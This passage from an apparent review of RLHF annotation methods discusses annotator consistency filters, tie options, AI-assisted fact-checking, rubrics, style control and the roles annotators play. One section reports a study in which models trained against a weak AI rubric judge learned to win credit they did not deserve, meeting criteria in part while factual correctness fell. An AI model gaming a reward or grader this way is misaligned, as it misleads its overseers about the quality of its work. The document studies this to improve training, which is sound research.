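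The analysis of flips sampled five annotators at a time. Compared with samples of all the annotators, the majority changed for 17 prompts when the samples came only from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. Small majorities therefore change fairly often whichever half the developer keeps, and a flip doesn't show that the new label is better.

The measure of inconsistency is also open to question. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary across random sets of the same person's ratings. An annotator who rates a mild question about self-harm low and a dangerous one high looks less consistent than someone who rates every prompt on the theme as extremely harmful. This may partly explain why the "consistent" annotators gave higher harm ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still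 unknown whether filtering improves a reward model.

The main problem with using these checks to detect the pull of justifiability is that an annotator with a firm habit passes them all. Someone who always picks the answer with numbered steps will still pick it if asked again a week later, if the answers are swapped, or if the question asks which answer is "more useful" instead of "better".

Filtering annotators for consistency can make the pull stronger. Suppose that 20 of 100 annotators always pick the tidier answer. The other 80 try to judge quality, and each picks the answer she favours on a hard pair 80% of the time. If she sees the pair twice, her choices have a 68% chance of matching. The developer shows each annotator 20 hard pairs twice and keeps those whose choices match on at least 14 pairs. All 20 in the first group pass, but only about 42 of the other 80 do, so the share of annotators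 who always pick the tidier answer rises from 20% to 32%.

Comparing annotators with each other doesn't solve this either. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that checks based on agreement leave a shared bias in place.

### Giving annotators something to check against

Annotators who can't check the facts have to choose on other grounds, so one remedy is to make checking easier. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*, using 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's model. People recruited online correctly judged whether a sentence was accurate 75.1% of the time, while an AI fact-checker with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time.

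Accuracy rose to 89.3% when the AI decided the cases it was confident about and a majority of human raters decided the 280 it was least sure of. It rose to 91.3% when those raters could also see the search results and quotations the AI had found. But raters relied too much on the AI when it showed them its verdict, explanation and confidence.

This difference makes sense if annotators look for reasons. They can easily defend the correct wing answer with a quotation explaining that the two streams of air don't arrive together. They can also easily defend an AI verdict ("the fact-checker marked it accurate"), whether or not the verdict is right. Jain and colleagues didn't test this interpretation, and raters may simply have trusted the tool.

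The search results shown as evidence also stopped helping as raters gained practice, and the forms of help that steered them towards a verdict began to harm their accuracy. *Show me the evidence* (2026) found that people didn't follow wrong advice more often when it came with explanations built around quoted evidence than when it came with no explanation, but it warns that cherry-picked quotations could be highly persuasive.

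A developer could go further and show annotators the correct answer, so they can compare both answers with it before choosing. This would protect against the confident wing answer, but it only works for questions with known answers. For many of those, an automatic check can replace the annotator.

### Allowing ties

A tie option lets an annotator who sees no difference between two answers rate them as equally good, so she doesn't need a reason to prefer one. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend options such as "unsure" and "cannot judge", and advise developers not to penalise annotators for using them.

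The developer must then decide what to do with the ties. Suppose 100 annotators compare two equally good answers. Sixty call it a tie, 30 choose the firmer answer and 10 choose the other. Dropping the ties discards the judgements of the 60 people who resisted the pull. The firmer answer then has 75% of the remaining votes and a lead of 1.10 in the Bradley–Terry model. If each tie instead counts as half a vote for each answer, the firmer answer has 60% and its lead shrinks to 0.41.

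*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* reaches a similar conclusion about comparing models. Its main analysis excludes ties, and the paper calls this a best case because including them reduces the estimated margins between closely matched models.

A tie option doesn't help when annotators use it to avoid work, which is why Nvidia left it out. Annotators may also declare a tie when one answer is clearly better, because the two are good in different ways and hard to compare, as in the studies of deferred choice. Some judges also don't declare ties when they should, as Tripathi and colleagues found with AI models. A developer should track how often each annotator declares a tie, and include some pairs with a known winner to catch those who overuse ties.

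### Judging correctness before style

If annotators judge correctness before presentation, a firm tone is less likely to sway their choice. But a ranking like Nvidia's, which puts correctness above formatting, doesn't help when the annotator misses an error.

Asking separate questions doesn't guarantee separate judgements either, as shown by the annotators who marked irrelevant answers as less factual. Hosking and colleagues tested which marked errors best predicted the overall quality scores, and found that factual errors and inconsistencies counted for less than they should have. The researchers suggest that precise instructions, several examples and a trained, knowledgeable group of annotators could partly solve the problem.

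A stronger version would divide the work between two groups. One would check a plain list of each answer's claims, without the original tone or layout, and the other would compare the full answers for clarity and usefulness. Someone checking the claim that "both streams of air reach the back edge together" would not be swayed by the answer's numbered steps, because they would not see them. Jain and colleagues similarly had raters check one sentence at a time, but did so because the right verdict was easier to establish for a sentence than for a whole answer.

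Judging each claim separately costs more, and it can miss faults that appear only when the claims are read together. For example, every sentence in an answer may be true, but the answer may still mislead by leaving something out. The developer also has to decide how much a small factual error should count against a much clearer explanation. An annotator who makes a single overall choice makes that decision implicitly.

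### Fixing the criteria in advance

On the reason-based account, an annotator may choose her reason after seeing which answer it would favour. Committing to criteria before she reads the answers gives her less freedom to do this. Wu recommends methods that require explicit criteria before a decision, though the choice-blindness study didn't test them. A rubric goes further, because someone else writes the criteria.

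Rubrics can shift the pull toward whichever criteria are easiest to mark as met. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained small models on medical and scientific questions. One AI judge applied the rubrics during training, and three stronger models from different companies then checked its marks.

When trained with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, the model learned to get credit it didn't deserve. Early in training on medical questions, all three stronger models rejected 39% of the criteria that the model had newly got credit for. By the end, all three rejected 65%. In science, the figure rose from 63% to 75%. The weak judge often gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, treated implied content as stated, or accepted a claim that was merely on the same topic. With a stronger judge, the rejected share stayed at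 15–28% and didn't trend upwards.

Training with a stronger judge didn't fix the problems with the rubrics. AI judges that used the rubric still preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without a rubric preferred the original model's. The gains were mainly in completeness and in criteria about whether an answer mentions something. Factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality fell.

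For example, a rubric for the wing question might give credit for mentioning the pressure difference, explaining the mechanism in order and referring to the shape of the wing. B meets all three criteria, and it loses nothing for its false second step unless the rubric's writer thought to include that error. Mahmoud and colleagues' judges were all AI models, so their study shows what a checklist rewards but not how human annotators would use one.

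Researchers have proposed ways to make rubrics harder to game. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step, so the model can't rely on a fixed template. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) groups criteria into dimensions and requires an answer to meet all the criteria in a dimension together, so meeting several easy ones can't make up for failing another in the same group. Neither method adds a criterion that the rubric's writer forgot.

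### Training annotators and changing the question

A developer can try to get people to choose the way the formula assumes, instead of changing the formula to fit people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of doing this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. People watched pairs of short journeys by a delivery vehicle on a grid and said which journey they preferred. They knew how many points each move and object was worth. The researchers wanted some people to judge by the points collected, and others by how far the vehicle's decisions fell short of the best possible ones.

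Showing people the relevant number worked for both standards, in groups of about 40. Teaching people to calculate it also worked for both, in groups of ten. Only the simpler standard, points collected, carried over when people moved to a new task. People who had learned the harder standard reported more trouble concentrating, and the researchers suspect fatigue.

The easiest method was to reword the question. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" produced a small but statistically significant shift in choices towards points collected, while asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no clear effect. In a further test, a question meant to encourage one standard significantly increased agreement with a different one.

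A developer could similarly ask "Which answer is more likely to be correct?" instead of "Which answer is better?", and train annotators on pairs where experts have already found the errors. But the results on the grid don't transfer directly, because the researchers knew the true score of every journey, and nobody has such a score for an open-ended answer.

Fitting the Bradley–Terry model is also the wrong goal by itself, because annotators who respond to quality plus justifiability can fit it perfectly, as the earlier algebra showed. Training helps only if it teaches annotators to recognise quality, and guidelines with worked examples that praise formatting may teach them to favour formatting instead.

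### Controlling for style

Style control removes the estimated effect of length and formatting from the scores after annotators have chosen. Arena has used it in the default view of its leaderboard since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026), a study that ranks models by people's votes. A developer could make the same correction when training a reward model.

The size of the correction varies between sets of votes. *RSI Arena* estimated a length weight of 0.169 in its first stage of voting, with a 95% interval that included zero, and 0.394 in its second. Arena's published 2024 figure was 0.249. A developer who used a weight from another dataset could easily correct too much or too little.

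It is also hard to tell whether the corrected scores are better. After Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted the French ranking for formatting, it agreed slightly less with capability tests and slightly more with four of LMArena's preference rankings, but none of these changes was statistically clear.

A more serious problem is that style control's fitted weights, like any fitted weight on justifiability, mix bias with real usefulness. The crossed experiment could supply a better correction. Suppose numbered steps add 0.3 to an answer's lead when annotators choose freely and 0.5 when they must give a reason. The developer could then subtract 0.2, the part the requirement added, and study the remaining 0.3 separately. Style control also can't correct for a feature nobody has measured, and most versions count formatting but not tone.

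### When a defensible choice is a mistake

These remedies are based on the assumption that the pull towards defensible answers is an error, but whether it is one depends on what the developer wants from annotators. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators' judgements: extension, evidence and authority.

Under extension, annotators stand in for the designers, who don't have time to judge every case themselves. OpenAI described its work on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in this way, and selected annotators partly by how often they agreed with its researchers. An annotator should therefore choose what the designers would choose. If the designers' guidelines say that formatting breaks ties, she is right to pick the tidier of two equally good answers, and being able to cite the rule shows that she has understood it. Picking the false wing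 answer is still a mistake if the designers would have rejected it after checking.

When annotators' judgments are treated as evidence, they tell the designers something the designers don't already know. On a factual question, the useful information is the annotator's belief. If she suspects that A is right but chooses B because she can defend it, her choice is biased because it hides the information the developer is paying for.

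Annotators can also provide evidence about what a community thinks, such as whether an expression is offensive. An annotator's own preference for numbered steps is then worth recording if she is part of a representative sample, but her guess about what a reviewer will accept is not.

On the authority view, annotators have some right to decide how the system behaves because they represent the public. Coyne doesn't discuss reason-based choice, but people who decide on behalf of others should arguably prefer choices they can justify to those people. So on politically disputed questions, annotators might be right to choose the answer they could defend in public. But a reason that satisfies a contractor's quality team may not satisfy fellow citizens.

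Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate tasks and using the role that suits each one. The extension role mostly suits tone and style, because the company has a legitimate interest in how its product sounds. The evidence role suits factual accuracy, and the authority role suits political controversy.

The same remedy can therefore be right for one task and wrong for another. Removing the effect of numbered steps makes sense when annotators are judging accuracy, but not when they are judging style, because the steps are part of the style. Dropping annotators who disagree with the rest may improve labels about facts, but it undermines a group meant to represent people who disagree. Coyne acknowledges that separating the tasks doesn't settle how to weigh accuracy against style when both feed into one model.

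Many instructions don't tell annotators which role they have. OpenAI asked its annotators to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne notes that an annotator could read this as a request to apply company policy, her own opinion or the community's standards. Simonson's point about unknown audiences suggests that she might then fall back on a safe reason, such as "it is more complete and better organised", so unclear instructions may strengthen the pull. A developer could easily add a sentence saying whose standard to apply, and could test its effect by giving two groups the same pairs with instructions that differ only in that sentence.
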